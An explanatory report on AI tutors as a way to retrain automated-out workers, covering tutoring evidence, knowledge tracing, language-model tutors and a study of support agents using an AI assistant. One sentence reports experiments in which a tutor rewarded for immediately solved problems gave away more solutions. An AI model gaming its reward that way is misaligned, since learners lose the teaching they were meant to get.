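# AI Tutoring as a Way to Retrain Workers Whose Jobs Are Automated

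## What is the case for retraining workers with AI tutors?

Retraining with AI tutors is a proposal for helping people who lose their jobs to AI or other automation. An AI tutor is software that sets problems and gives hints and feedback, and is meant to improve what the learner can do without it. Supporters hope it could teach adults the skills of a new occupation faster than a course or years of experience would, and for less money than a human teacher, so that displaced workers find new work sooner.

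Rachel Lipson of Harvard's Project on Workforce puts US spending on active labour market policy (public programmes that help people into work, including training) at about 0.1% of GDP, second to last in the OECD group of mostly rich countries (quoted in Frueh, 2025, *Retraining Workers for the Age of AI*). But RAISE US, a bipartisan nonprofit, is starting with more than $500 million for new forms of education and training (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*).

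A hypothetical support agent at a software company spends most of each shift on password resets, billing queries and failed logins. The company then installs a chatbot to handle these, leaving fewer but harder requests. The agent would like to move into IT support, which involves setting up laptops, tracing network faults and managing staff accounts. Some skills carry over, such as calming angry people and asking questions that narrow down a fault. But the agent has never configured a router, has no IT certificate, and has perhaps six free hours a week.

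Some customer service workers are in this position. Uber laid off 10% of its customer service team in favour of AI (Moon, 2026, *Uber lays off 10 percent of its customer service team*). Salesforce, a business software company, went from about 9,000 support staff to about 5,000, and its chief executive credited AI agents with handling millions of conversations, according to the trade publication Customer Experience Dive.

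Layoffs on that scale are still the exception. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) describes a survey of 275 service leaders by the research firm Gartner, in which 21% said their organisations had cut agents because of AI, while 39% were moving agents into other business units and 71% into different roles within service and support. About 7% had already rehired people after earlier cuts. An earlier survey, in Gartner's *85% of Service and Support Leaders are Expanding Human Agent Responsibilities* (2026), found that 31% had made or were planning AI-driven layoffs of frontline staff. The need for new skills therefore extends well beyond workers who are laid off. Agents moved to another unit also have to learn a new job, but they are paid while they learn, whereas laid-off agents have to retrain without a salary and then find a new employer.

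### The hopeful argument

One-to-one teaching works. A tutor can see where a learner is stuck, go back a step, and skip what the learner already knows, which a teacher with a class of thirty can rarely do. In 1984 the education researcher Benjamin Bloom reported that pupils with their own tutor outscored pupils in ordinary classes by 2 standard deviations. A standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores spread around their average, and researchers use it to compare effects across tests. If an IT certification exam has an average score of 70 and an SD of 10, a gain of 1 SD is 10 points, which would put an average candidate ahead of about 84% of candidates. A gain of 2 SD would put them ahead of about 98%.

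Bloom's figure came from small trials, and later work has not matched it. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) cites it alongside a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) in which human tutoring typically raised scores by about 0.37 SD. On the imaginary exam that is 3.7 points, which would move an average candidate to about the 64th percentile. The case for AI tutors can still be made with the smaller number, because it is a good result for an educational programme.

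Cost has kept tutoring from most people. Bloom called his finding the "2 sigma problem" because no public school system could pay for a tutor for every pupil, and adults are even harder to serve. The American Institutes for Research, a US research organisation, points out that most of the effective training programmes take a lot of time from both instructors and learners, and that workers without degrees have to fit training around jobs, travel and child care. Tutoring software is available at any hour, and once it is built, each additional learner adds little to the cost.

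Large language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text that can hold a conversation and answer questions, strengthen this part of the argument. The National Academies judge that older teaching programs were often clunky and dull, but see promise in newer tutors that could reproduce some of the advantages of personal instruction at much lower cost. *AI and the Future of Workforce Training* (Oschinski, Crawford and Wu, 2024) describes a commercial product that generates lessons of under ten minutes, which frontline workers take at the start of a shift and which adjust to how each worker did last time. If a machine can do for a few dollars what a human tutor does for thousands, one-to-one teaching becomes affordable for displaced adults.

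Three prominent labour economists give qualified support to retraining workers with AI tutors. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) include helping people learn skills faster among the ways AI could make human work more valuable, and they consider AI underused for all of these purposes. They attribute this partly to incentives, since leading firms expect to earn more from tools that automate expertise than from tools that build it.

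The 0.37 SD effect comes from children, which makes it weaker evidence for adults. Effects also tend to be larger in the earlier grades, when teachers or paid assistants do the tutoring, and when sessions take place during the school day. None of these conditions applies to a 45-year-old studying alone after a shift. The National Academies wrote in 2025 that there was not yet much clear evidence of how AI tutors compare with a human tutor or with no tutor. People who run such projects are cautious too. In *Intentional Design in AI Adoption, Not Just Speed*, Amin and Johnson, writing from two organisations that adopted AI early in job training, want proof that a tool advances their mission before they keep it.

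### Tutor, assistant and simulated practice

Discussions of AI and skills often conflate AI tutors, AI assistants and simulated practice. An AI tutor, as the term is used here, is meant to teach. An AI assistant helps a worker finish the task at hand, whether or not the worker learns from it. In simulated practice, a worker rehearses with an AI that plays a customer, patient or colleague.

The same language model could serve the support agent in all of these ways. For a laptop that will not connect to the company network, an assistant displays the likely fix while the caller waits, and the agent reads it out and closes the ticket. A tutor presents a faulty configuration, asks for a diagnosis, and offers a hint if the agent goes wrong. In simulated practice, the AI plays an impatient employee who describes the fault badly, and the agent has to ask questions to get the facts. Another recurring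 term, "intelligent tutoring system", means a tutor that keeps an estimate of what each learner knows and uses it to choose problems and hints. Engineers built most of these systems before large language models existed.

Acemoglu and colleagues make a similar distinction using hypothetical tools for aircraft technicians. Their "Aviation Maintenance Automator" uses a hard-hat camera to guide an untrained person through each repair, without making that person a technician. Their "AMT Assistant" recommends tests and procedures to a trained, experienced technician. It can also generate realistic practice cases, much as a flight simulator does for pilots. The same product may therefore be used for assistance or for practice, so its label is a poor guide to what its users learn.

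Margaret Beier, a psychologist at Rice University whom Frueh quotes, defines reskilling as gaining skills for a new role and upskilling as enhancing skills for the current one. An agent who gets quicker at customer chats is upskilling, while one who moves to the IT desk is reskilling. Success at upskilling is weak evidence that reskilling will work, because a beginner in a new occupation lacks the background that makes a short lesson useful.

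The other distinction is between what people can do with AI and what they can do without it. Unassisted performance is the test of learning in everything that follows. Oschinski and colleagues warn against equating productivity with learning, since a worker may close more tickets with an assistant and be no better at the job without it. Accidents occasionally let researchers measure unassisted performance. In *Generative AI at Work*, for example, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) looked at how support agents performed while their AI assistant was out of service.

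It matters what the agent can do alone, even though the IT desk will have AI as well, because an employer pays for what a person adds to the tool. If anybody can do the work by following the screen, as with the aircraft automator, the employer has little reason to pay for training or experience. Somebody also has to notice when the screen is wrong. Testing without AI is harder to justify for skills that nobody will use unaided again, and a sensible training programme would drop those skills.

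### Six conditions

For a tutor to move the agent into lasting work, several things have to go right in turn.

To benefit from an AI tutor, a worker has to use it and learn more per hour than a course or ordinary experience would have taught. Many people who get access to online learning do not use it, and the National Academies list low uptake among the problems of online tutoring programmes started during the pandemic. A higher score after twice the study time is a gain but not faster learning, which matters to someone with six free hours a week. Beier notes that older learners can do as well as younger ones in self-directed study but often need more time and effort.

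The agent must then be able to use the skill without the AI. The skill must also transfer to tasks or settings outside the lessons. Answering multiple-choice questions about networks is different from fixing a failed router in an office while a manager watches. An employer then has to hire the agent, which depends on vacancies and on whether recruiters trust the certificate. Finally, the job has to last. Acemoglu and colleagues think AI will probably automate many core roles in customer service, and IT support may not be safer, since help desks also handle simple requests such as password resets.

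The table follows 1,000 displaced agents through these conditions. All the figures are invented. Each share applies only to the people who remain after the steps above it.

| Condition | Invented share who pass | People left of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| They use the tutor in earnest | 0.5 | 500 |
| They learn more per hour than on a course | 0.8 | 400 |
| The skill remains with the AI off | 0.7 | 280 |
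| The skill transfers to the job | 0.6 | 168 |
| An employer hires them | 0.5 | 84 |
| The job lasts | 0.8 | 67 |

Although no share in the table is very low, the four conditions that concern learning multiply to 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.17, and the labour market reduces the result to about 7 in 100. Getting more people to use the tutor could help more than improving its teaching. If everyone who used it learned faster, the result would rise from 67 to 84 in 1,000. If everyone used the tutor as it stands, the result would double to 134, provided that the reluctant half did as well as the keen half, which is doubtful.

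Supporters can fairly reply that a cheap tool can be worthwhile even with a low success rate. If the tutor cost $50 for each person offered it (again an invented figure), the 67 lasting jobs would cost about $750 each, which would be a bargain. But that is the cost per job only if the tutor was responsible for all 67, and some of those people would have found IT work anyway, with the help of a library book or a friend's recommendation.

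### How to read a trial

A randomized trial can estimate how many workers would have managed without the AI tutor. Researchers choose by lottery who in a group of eligible people gets the tutor. Because the assignment is random, the two groups are alike on average in motivation, prior knowledge and free evenings, as well as in ways nobody measured. If the group with the tutor later does better by more than luck would explain, the tutor is the likely cause. Differences due to luck tend to be larger in small trials, which is one reason to be wary of Bloom's 2 SD result.

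Only a study that compares an AI tutor with a course can test the claim that AI teaches faster than courses do. Workers with a tutor may learn more than workers who get no teaching and still learn less than workers in an evening class.

A trial of a voluntary tool can estimate both the effect of being offered the tool and the effect of using it. Suppose that researchers offer a tutor to 500 trainees and withhold it from another 500, and that all of them take the earlier exam with an SD of 10 points. Half of those offered the tutor use it, which raises their scores by 4 points, while the other half ignore it and gain nothing. The effect of the offer is the average gain over all 500, which is 2 points, or 0.2 SD. The effect of use is 4 points, or 0.4 SD. Analysts calculate the effect of use by dividing the effect of the offer by take-up, the share of people offered the tool who use it (2 ÷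 0.5 = 4). This is valid only if the offer does nothing for those who ignore it and nobody in the comparison group gets the tutor. The effect of the offer is more useful to a training agency deciding how to spend its budget, while the effect of use is more useful to the agent deciding whether to give up six evening hours.

Comparing users with non-users within the group that had access does not isolate the tutor's effect. Trainees who log many sessions tend to have quiet homes, steady hours and some confidence in their ability to study, and they would probably have scored higher even without a tutor. Vendors' reports that heavy users do best may reflect these advantages. There have been few trials of AI tutors in job training that avoid this problem. One grew out of a project in which the American Institutes for Research and Per Scholas, a nonprofit that trains people for IT careers, built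 an intelligent tutoring system for a certification exam much like the one the agent would face.

### Why customer support comes up so often

Researchers know more about AI and learning on the job in customer support than in most other occupations, largely because the work is easy to observe. Companies widely record and digitize support conversations, according to a research summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Output is also easy to count. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured the number of customer issues an agent resolves per hour, and few teachers or nurses have a comparable measure. Turnover is chronically high, according to Stanford's business school, so researchers always have beginners to study and employers have a strong reason to train them quickly.

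Customer service work is also well suited to automation. Companies can use recorded conversations to adapt language models to the job, and customer service was among the industries with the highest rates of AI adoption even before the current models. The workers whose learning is best documented are therefore in an occupation that may need fewer people, and researchers have mostly measured how well they do their current jobs.

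## How does an AI tutor teach?

An AI tutor repeatedly sets a problem, checks the learner's work, gives feedback or a hint, and uses the result to choose what comes next. Kulik and Fletcher (2016), in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, describe this cycle with two terms from the computer scientist Kurt VanLehn. The inner loop is the help a learner gets during a problem, and the outer loop is the feedback at the end and the choice of the next problem. Simpler teaching programs have only the outer loop, while intelligent tutoring systems have both.

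### One fault from start to finish

Suppose the support agent who hopes to move to the IT desk logs in one evening. The screen shows an invented call in which a customer's laptop has joined the office Wi-Fi but can't open any website. The agent checks a simulated laptop and finds that it has a valid network address and can reach both the router and, by numerical address, a server outside the building. The agent decides that the router has failed and restarts it.

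That is a mistake, because the outside server could not have answered through a dead router. The program immediately marks the step as wrong and displays a general hint to look again at which checks succeeded. The second hint is more specific, that the laptop can reach a server by number but not by name. A third would give the answer, which is to check the DNS settings, which tell the laptop where to look up the numerical address behind a website's name. After the second hint, the agent opens the settings, finds a mistyped address and corrects it. The program then shows a short explanation in case the agent guessed. The next problem also involves name lookup, but the customer complains about email. The program skips Wi-Fi passwords because the agent has already got them right several times.

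The software needs some knowledge of the task to mark the restart as wrong. *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor* (Corbett and Anderson, 1992) describes a system with several hundred programming rules, enough for it to solve each exercise itself. The system compared every step a student took with the steps its rules allowed.

The IT-support tutor for Per Scholas is simpler. Course instructors wrote its feedback and hints in advance (Cade, Amin and colleagues, 2023, *Piloting Intelligent Tutoring Systems to Enhance Sectoral Training Programs*). Each scenario has roughly ten questions in the style of the certification exam. Learners who answer wrongly get one hint and a second try, then an explanation whether or not the second answer is right. An on-screen fellow student agrees with the learner's wrong answers so that the tutor can correct that character, which is meant to make the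 correction easier for the learner to take. When the team showed a prototype to 12 learners and 7 instructors, 7 of the 19 found this character confusing, and 11 wanted fuller explanations and hints.

### Estimating what the learner knows

A single answer is weak evidence of whether a learner has a skill, because people who have it sometimes slip and people who lack it sometimes guess correctly. Bayesian knowledge tracing uses a series of right and wrong answers to estimate the probability that the learner has the skill. Corbett and Anderson used it in their programming tutor, and *KT Learning Lab 1*, a set of online teaching notes, describes it as still the most widely used method of its kind in large systems.

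The method treats each skill separately and assumes that a learner either has it or does not. It needs four numbers per skill, which developers usually estimate from the records of earlier learners. For finding a name-lookup fault, they might be:

- Prior, 0.40: the chance that the learner already has the skill.
- Slip, 0.10: the chance that someone who has the skill answers wrongly.
- Guess, 0.20: the chance that someone who lacks the skill answers correctly.
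- Learning rate, 0.15: the chance that someone who lacks the skill picks it up from one problem and its feedback.

Badrinath, Wang and Pardos (2021) set out the update in *pyBKT*. With K for the current estimate, s for slip, g for guess and t for the learning rate, it runs:

After a correct answer: new K = K(1 − s) ÷ (K(1 − s) + (1 − K)g)

After a wrong answer: new K = Ks ÷ (Ks + (1 − K)(1 − g))

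Then, in either case, the learning step: final K = new K + (1 − new K)t

The arithmetic is easier to follow with 100 trainees. Forty have the skill, and 36 of them answer correctly while 4 slip. Sixty lack it, and 12 of them guess correctly while 48 answer wrongly. Of the 48 correct answers (36 + 12), 36 come from people with the skill, so a correct answer raises the estimated probability that a trainee has the skill from 0.40 to 36 ÷ 48 = 0.75. The learning step adds 15% of the remaining 0.25, which brings the estimate to about 0.79. Of the 52 wrong answers (4 + 48), only 4 come from people with the skill, so a wrong answer lowers the estimate from 0.40 to 4 ÷ 52, or about 0.08. The learning step then raises it to about 0.22, because the trainee may have learned something from the correction.

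According to *KT Learning Lab 1*, the calculation uses only the first attempt at each problem, and systems usually score a request for help as a wrong answer. The agent's success after two hints therefore does not count, and the estimate stands at 0.22.

The tutor compares this number with a threshold. Corbett and Anderson set theirs at 0.95, and students kept getting exercises until every skill in a section reached it. This is a form of mastery learning, in which students must show they know the earlier material before starting anything new. With the numbers above, a learner who makes no mistakes moves on after two problems, while one who gets the first problem wrong needs four.

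| Problem | Estimate if every answer is right | Estimate if only the first is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.952, moves on | 0.62 |
| 3 | | 0.90 |
| 4 | | 0.98, moves on |

Correct answers are weaker evidence when they are easier to guess. On a true-or-false question, where the chance of guessing correctly is 0.50, the same first correct answer would raise the estimate only to about 0.55 before the learning step. A tutor that relies on such questions needs to ask more of them to reach the same confidence.

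The estimate can also be wrong. Corbett and Anderson followed 25 students through an introductory programming course. Students who needed many extra exercises did worse on the final quiz than those who needed few (a correlation of −0.44), which suggests that the tutor had not brought everyone to mastery. One possible reason is that the tutor used the same four numbers for every student, and so overestimated how much the slower ones had learned. Another is that some students had found shortcuts that worked in the exercises but not in harder problems. The quiz also took place in a different programming environment, so it tested transfer as well as learning.

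The standard method also assumes that nobody forgets. Badrinath and colleagues cite research in which students became less accurate as more time passed since their last answer, and newer versions of the method, such as *StanBKT* (2026), include a forgetting rate. A tutor without a forgetting rate will probably overestimate how much someone remembers if they study six hours a week and may not start the new job for months.

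### Why this could be faster

A class has to move at one pace, but learners need very different amounts of time. Fletcher and Kulik, in a shorter article also called *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, cite a ratio of about 5 to 1 between the slowest and fastest pupils in elementary school classrooms, and about 7 to 1 among undergraduates learning to program. They attribute much of the gap to what people already know, and expect it to widen with age and experience. In Corbett and Anderson's course, everyone completed 40 required exercises, and the tutor then assigned each student between 1 and 49 more. Without the mastery rule, some students would have had far too little practice or others far too much.

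If a third of a 60-hour course covered skills an experienced support agent already had, such as questioning customers and writing up tickets, skipping that material would save 20 hours, or more than three weeks of evenings. The tutor would need some of that time to find out what the agent knows, since in the example above even a learner who gets everything right must solve two problems per skill.

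Immediate feedback also saves time because the agent has only one step to review. If the agent had sent off a written diagnosis and got it back two days later marked wrong, they would have to go back through several checks and inferences to find the error. Corbett and Anderson report that students using their tutors generally finished exercises faster than other students and did as well or better on tests afterwards.

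Software can also simulate rare faults on demand. A new technician might wait a year for a particular failure to occur, and then watch a senior colleague fix it. SOPHIE, a training system for electronics technicians that its developers described in 1982, put a fault in a simulated power supply for the trainee to find. Trainees typed questions in ordinary English, such as what the voltage at a certain transistor was and what it should be. When one trainee asked to replace a part that was not the cause, the program questioned the trainee about how that part had failed, to lead the search back to the real fault.

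### What evaluations found before language models

Kulik and Fletcher explain that Bloom's claim that tutoring raises scores by 2 SD rested on two studies by graduate students. Both compared an ordinary class with a group that used mastery learning and a group that used mastery learning and also had trained undergraduate tutors. Mastery learning without tutors raised scores by 1.2 SD, and adding tutors raised them by another 0.8 SD. Neither study tested tutoring alone. Across five meta-analyses of human tutoring that Kulik and Fletcher list, the median gain was 0.40 SD.

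That correction helps the case for software, which can enforce a mastery rule as easily as a person can and has a much lower human standard to match. In VanLehn's 2011 review, software that checks each step of a learner's work came close to human tutors, largely because the humans fell so far short of 2 SD. The University of Pennsylvania's *Intelligent Tutoring Systems* gives the gains as 0.31 SD for checking only final answers, 0.76 for checking steps and 0.79 for human tutors. The review only partly supported what VanLehn (2012) describes as a common belief, that tutoring works better the more often tutor and learner interact. On that view, programs that check only answers should do worst, followed by those that check each step, those that ask about the reasoning behind each step, and finally human tutors.

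In the same review, programs that asked about the reasoning within a step raised scores by only 0.40 SD, even though their design was more elaborate. Judging by Kulik and Fletcher's data, the comparison groups probably explain this result. Several evaluations compared students who used these programs with students who read text from the tutor's own lessons, and who therefore got much of the same teaching. Compared with ordinary classes, both kinds of tutor raised scores by about 0.6 SD.

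Kulik and Fletcher reviewed 50 evaluations, selected from about 550 reports, that compared an intelligent tutoring system with conventional teaching. The tutored group scored higher in 46 of them, and the median gain was 0.66 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 75th percentile. Two very large results from a US Navy tutor for computer technicians have little effect on this median.

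The results depended heavily on the type of test. The average gain was 0.73 SD in 38 evaluations that used locally written tests, but 0.13 SD in the nine that used standardized tests. On the imaginary certification exam with an SD of 10 points, those gains would be about 7 points and 1 point. Within a single study of an early algebra tutor, students also gained more on problem-solving tests that matched the lessons (0.99 SD) than on standardized multiple-choice tests (0.36 SD).

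Kulik and Fletcher took the gap between results on developers' tests and standardized tests as a sign that the tutors taught what they were built to teach, which the standardized tests hardly measured. A sceptic could conclude instead that the tutors mostly prepared students for the developers' tests, though Kulik and Fletcher had excluded evaluations whose tests reused questions from the lessons. Either way, how much the agent usefully gains depends on how closely the lessons resemble the work.

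Gains averaged 0.75 SD in colleges and other adult settings and 0.44 SD in schools, but the school evaluations were more likely to use standardized tests. When Kulik and Fletcher compared only evaluations with the same type of test, neither age nor any other feature of the studies made a significant difference.

How people used the software also mattered. In one study, an experienced teacher's classes gained 0.96 SD from a geometry tutor, while the classes of two teachers new to it did 0.23 SD worse than ordinary classes. The experienced teacher walked around helping students who were stuck, while the other two graded papers. In another study, the benefit disappeared when the software took about a minute longer to reply, and returned the next day after technicians fixed the delays. Displaced workers studying at home have no teacher in the room, so they may not get the better results without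 some human support.

### What language models add and what they lack

Writing a tutor by hand is slow. Developers at the University of Memphis told Cade and colleagues that experienced staff typically spend 40 hours writing one hour of tutoring. Three instructors at Per Scholas, who were new to the task and started from existing practice questions, spent about 40 hours in total writing three scenarios of 15 to 20 minutes each. A large language model removes most of this work. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) note in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, a survey of 88 studies, that a developer can now create a fluent tutor with a single prompt. Developers therefore don't need to spend months writing new lessons when the certificate changes or an employer uses unusual equipment.

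A language model can also converse much more freely than SOPHIE, which could discuss only one power supply. It can respond to the agent's reasons for suspecting the router, explain DNS again with a different comparison, or play an annoyed customer who keeps insisting that nothing has changed.

Fletcher and Kulik list four components of an intelligent tutoring system: a model of the subject, a model of the learner, a model of teaching methods, and a means of communication. A language model already provides a means of communication and broad knowledge of most subjects, but developers still have to add the models of the learner and of teaching methods. Adak and colleagues found that only 20 of the 88 studies used systems that kept an explicit estimate of what the learner knew, and that this estimate affected what the tutor did next in only 14.

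Pasting the learner's history into the prompt may not be enough to make a language model adapt its teaching to the learner. *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?* (Borchers and Shou, 2025) took 75 situations from a real tutoring system and tested whether three language models changed their replies when one piece of information was removed, such as the student's errors or the skills involved. According to *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the replies changed noticeably only when the student's errors were missing. Hooshyar and colleagues also asked a language model to predict whether students would answer their next question correctly. A small, specialized knowledge-tracing model predicted this better, even after the language model had nearly 198 hours of extra training. The language model's estimates of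 a student's knowledge also sometimes moved in the wrong direction. Borchers and Shou tested models from 2024, and current ones are far more capable, so these results are more useful for deciding what developers should check than for judging what today's models can do.

Another problem is that a model trained to be correct and helpful tends to give the full answer, which a good tutor often withholds. The router mistake was useful to the agent because it led to a second look at the evidence. A chatbot that immediately gave the right DNS setting would have prevented that. Adak and colleagues describe experiments with simulated students in which a tutor gave away more solutions when it was rewarded for problems that students solved immediately. Developers can limit how much help the tutor gives at each turn, but they also have to plan for learners who keep pressing for the answer.

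A language model does not guarantee accuracy either. The Per Scholas instructors and their colleagues reviewed every explanation before learners saw it, but a language model writes its explanations on the spot, and a beginner may not know enough to notice a plausible mistake. A second model can check the first, but it may make the same errors. For a task like repairing the broken connection, a simulated laptop is a more reliable check because it shows whether the repair worked.

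Hooshyar and colleagues recommend combining the two kinds of system by using a dedicated learner model alongside the language model. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar design, a chatbot tutor for programming, in ten Taipei high schools. Choosing each student's next problem adaptively, instead of following a fixed order, raised scores on an unassisted final exam by 0.15 standard deviations.

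## Do customer support agents learn from an AI assistant or only lean on it?

Some of the best evidence that people pick up job skills from AI comes from a tool that was not designed to teach. In 2020 a large American software company began giving its customer support agents an AI assistant that suggested replies during customer chats. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson and colleagues, *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2025) analyses the records of 5,172 agents and about 3 million chats. The paper measures how much faster agents worked with the assistant and examines what happened when the assistant broke down.

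The agents answered technical questions from small business owners in the United States. About half of the chats were about payroll, taxes or access to accounts. Nearly nine in ten agents worked outside the US, mainly in the Philippines. The average chat lasted about 40 minutes, and agents spent much of it finding the fault. Turnover was so high that the company counted anyone with more than six months in the job as very experienced.

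### The assistant and its rollout

The assistant ran on a version of OpenAI's GPT language model from that period. Its developer trained the model further on the company's past chats, labeled by whether the agent had solved the problem, how long it took, and whether the company rated that agent a top performer. The developer wanted the model to generate replies like those of the best agents. For example, top agents often asked more questions before diagnosing the problem, which takes longer at first but avoids work on the wrong problem.

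During a chat, the agent saw suggested messages and links to technical documents, and could send, edit or ignore them. When the model had too few examples of a situation, it displayed nothing. Even on an ordinary day, 30–40% of chats had no suggestions. The system was an assistant rather than a tutor, because it set no exercises and never deliberately withheld an answer.

The company used a lottery to decide who got the tool only in an August 2020 pilot with about 50 agents. Before using it, each agent had to attend a three-hour online session, which only two people were qualified to run, and the company had bought a limited number of licences. Managers also avoided sending a whole team to the same session, because customers would have had to wait. People doing the same job in the same office therefore got the tool at different times, largely because of scheduling. On an average team, the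 share of agents with the assistant rose from about 5% in October 2020 to about 70% in January 2021.

Agents resolved about 2.0 issues per hour before they got the assistant and 2.5 afterwards, but they had also gained experience, and some months are easier than others. Because agents got the assistant at different times, Brynjolfsson and colleagues could compare each agent's change with the change over the same months among agents without it. After they also adjusted for time in the job, the remaining gain was 0.30 issues per hour, or 15%.

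Managers might still have given access to agents who were about to improve anyway. To check, the researchers used the date when anyone on an agent's team first got access, which managers could less easily tailor to individuals. The estimate rose to 0.55. The 22 pilot agents who got the tool by lottery also gained about as much as the main sample, but the researchers had to compare them with other colleagues because they could not identify the lottery's control group in the data.

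Most of the gain came from speed. Chats were 3.7 minutes shorter, and agents handled more of them at once. On average, customer satisfaction and the share of problems solved hardly changed.

The assistant helped weaker and newer agents most. The least skilled fifth, as measured by their earlier speed, resolution rate and customer ratings, resolved 36% more issues per hour, while the most skilled fifth resolved no more than before. Agents in their first month resolved 0.7 more issues per hour, and those with over a year in the job showed no increase. The best agents also solved a slightly smaller share of problems and got slightly lower satisfaction scores. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the tool's recommendations may have distracted them, or led them to send an adequate reply instead of writing a better one. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research on AI and employment, considers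 the cause unclear, but says these agents may have relied too much on the tool or failed to adapt its suggestions to what they already knew.

### Two months instead of six

New agents resolved about 1.8 issues per hour, with or without the assistant. Those who had it from the start reached 2.5 after two months and more than 3 after five months, while those who never had it took eight to ten months to reach about 2.5. On several measures, agents with two months' experience and the assistant did at least as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it.

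Saving four months or more would matter a great deal to someone who has to change jobs. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this an experience curve rather than a "learning curve", because the figures don't show which agents are learning and which are only following recommendations. Suppose that a business owner can't track employees' hours on a work trip. One agent knows that the cheaper version of the software lacks this feature, while another doesn't know but sends a suggested message that explains it. Both close the chat in the same time and the company records the same output for each, even though only the first could answer the question again without the assistant.

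The timing of the gains suggests that agents leaned on the assistant more than they learned from it. Output jumped in the first month with the assistant, rose a little more in the second, and then stayed level. Learning usually builds up more gradually than the immediate help a useful tool gives. Agents who got access in their fifth month also started improving faster at that point.

The assistant also saved the most time on the topics an individual agent had handled least often, shortening those chats by 15%, compared with 10% on the topics that agent knew best. It was evidently supplying knowledge that agents lacked, but this does not show whether they remembered it. *AI and jobs* takes a less hopeful view and describes the case as automation of part of the work, with novices relying on ready-made suggestions.

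Another weakness of the curves is that they do not follow a fixed group of people. Among agents with less than six months in the job, the assistant was associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the share who left, from 25%. The tool may therefore have changed which agents were still there in month eight. Brynjolfsson and colleagues are cautious about the result on departures because the company may have given access to agents it expected to keep.

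### What happened when the assistant failed

On the morning of 10 September 2020, a software engineer at the AI firm crashed the system while testing how much traffic it could handle. The share of chats without suggestions rose to almost 100%. Other outages lasted from a few minutes to a few hours, and some affected only part of the workforce. For example, an agent who had signed in before a crash might keep getting suggestions while a colleague who signed in later got none.

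Brynjolfsson and colleagues used these failures as a rough test of unassisted performance. They identified periods when large outages affected many chats from the AI firm's technical reports. They compared the length of agents' chats during those periods with the length of the same agents' chats before they had the assistant, adjusting for the month and time in the job. If agents had learned from the tool rather than only leaned on it, their chats should have stayed shorter during outages instead of returning to roughly the old length.

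Chat length was the only outcome the researchers could use, because the company recorded problems solved and customer satisfaction as monthly averages for each agent, which can't show the effect of a two-hour outage.

| Situation | Chat length compared with before the assistant |
|---|---|
| Assistant working | 10–15% shorter, almost immediately |
| Outage, all agents | Little change after one month of access, clearly shorter after three |
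| Outage, the third of agents who first followed suggestions most | Much shorter, and soon |
| Outage, the third of agents who first followed suggestions least | No shorter, even after long access |

After agents had used the tool for one month, most of the benefit disappeared when the suggestions did, as we would expect if they were only relying on it. After three months, agents stayed faster without it. This difference is the study's best evidence of learning, because reliance alone would not explain why agents do better in an outage the longer they have had the tool.

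Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted a suggestion as followed if the agent copied it or typed something very similar. Agents followed 38% of suggestions on average, and the last two rows of the table group them by how many they followed in their first month. The agents who copied most also retained most, even though good tutors often withhold answers. The researchers explain this by noting that an agent who sends a suggestion sees how the customer reacts. Some suggestions involved unfamiliar habits, such as pausing to recap the conversation or showing more enthusiasm, and an agent who never tried them would not discover that customers liked them.

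The company's ordinary training gave agents fewer suggestions to try than the assistant did. Managers met each agent once a week and could review only a few chats. They often pointed out a poor result, such as a long average chat time, without explaining how to improve it. The assistant offered specific wording when the agent needed it, and the customer's reply provided a kind of feedback.

Agents who mostly ignored the suggestions still benefited while the tool was working. The fifth of agents who followed the fewest suggestions resolved about 10% more issues per hour, compared with close to 25% more for the fifth who followed the most. Agents who followed few suggestions were no faster during outages, so the tool probably helped them with an occasional difficult chat without teaching them much.

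### Doubts about the outage test

The estimates are noisy and suspiciously large. During outages, chats were 15–25% shorter than before the assistant was introduced, a bigger reduction than when it was working. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that outages were rare and not necessarily random, so they may have coincided with different kinds of chats. Agents may also have finished each chat sooner because they took on fewer at a time while the system was down. Whatever the reason, nobody can use these figures to work out how much of the 15% gain was learning.

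With so few outages, it is also hard to separate the effect of longer exposure from what was unusual about particular days. When the system crashed on 10 September 2020, the first agents had had access for only weeks, so the estimates for three months of exposure must come from later outages. Adjusting for the month removes anything that affected all chats that month, such as the tax season, but not anything unusual about a few particular hours.

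If some agents kept getting suggestions during an outage, part of what looks like learning could be direct help from the assistant. This would also make the agents who followed suggestions most often look better than the rest, since they would have benefited more from the remaining suggestions. Nearly all suggestions disappeared in the September crash, so this is probably a small problem, at least for outages of that kind.

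Agents chose how many suggestions to follow, so the difference between those who followed many and those who followed few is weaker evidence of learning than it looks. Those who tried the tool most in their first month may have been the keenest to improve, and may also have learned more from their managers' advice. A company could test whether agents learn from the tool by hiding suggestions from randomly chosen agents in some of their chats, then later comparing how all the agents do without suggestions.

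Agents who were reluctant at first followed more of the AI's suggestions over time, perhaps because they found them useful. But the most skilled agents increased their use just as quickly, even though the quality of their work fell slightly. People may come to use a tool more because it is convenient, not because it makes them better at the job.

Finally, an agent can shorten a chat by giving up early. When the assistant was working, greater speed did not reduce quality on average, but there is no measure of quality for the outages. Some agents probably learned to handle familiar kinds of chats faster and could do so for a few hours without help, but the test cannot establish that they solved problems better or that they would still have been faster after six months in another job.

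### Did the best agents' methods spread?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked for signs that weaker agents were adopting the habits of stronger ones. They used software that scores how similar two texts are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical in meaning. The average similarity between chats by the most and least skilled agents was 0.55 before the assistant and 0.61 among agents who had it. This is a sizeable change, given that a skilled agent's own chats from before and after the assistant had a similarity of only 0.67. Less skilled agents changed their writing more than skilled ones did, so most of the convergence came from less skilled agents writing more like the top performers.

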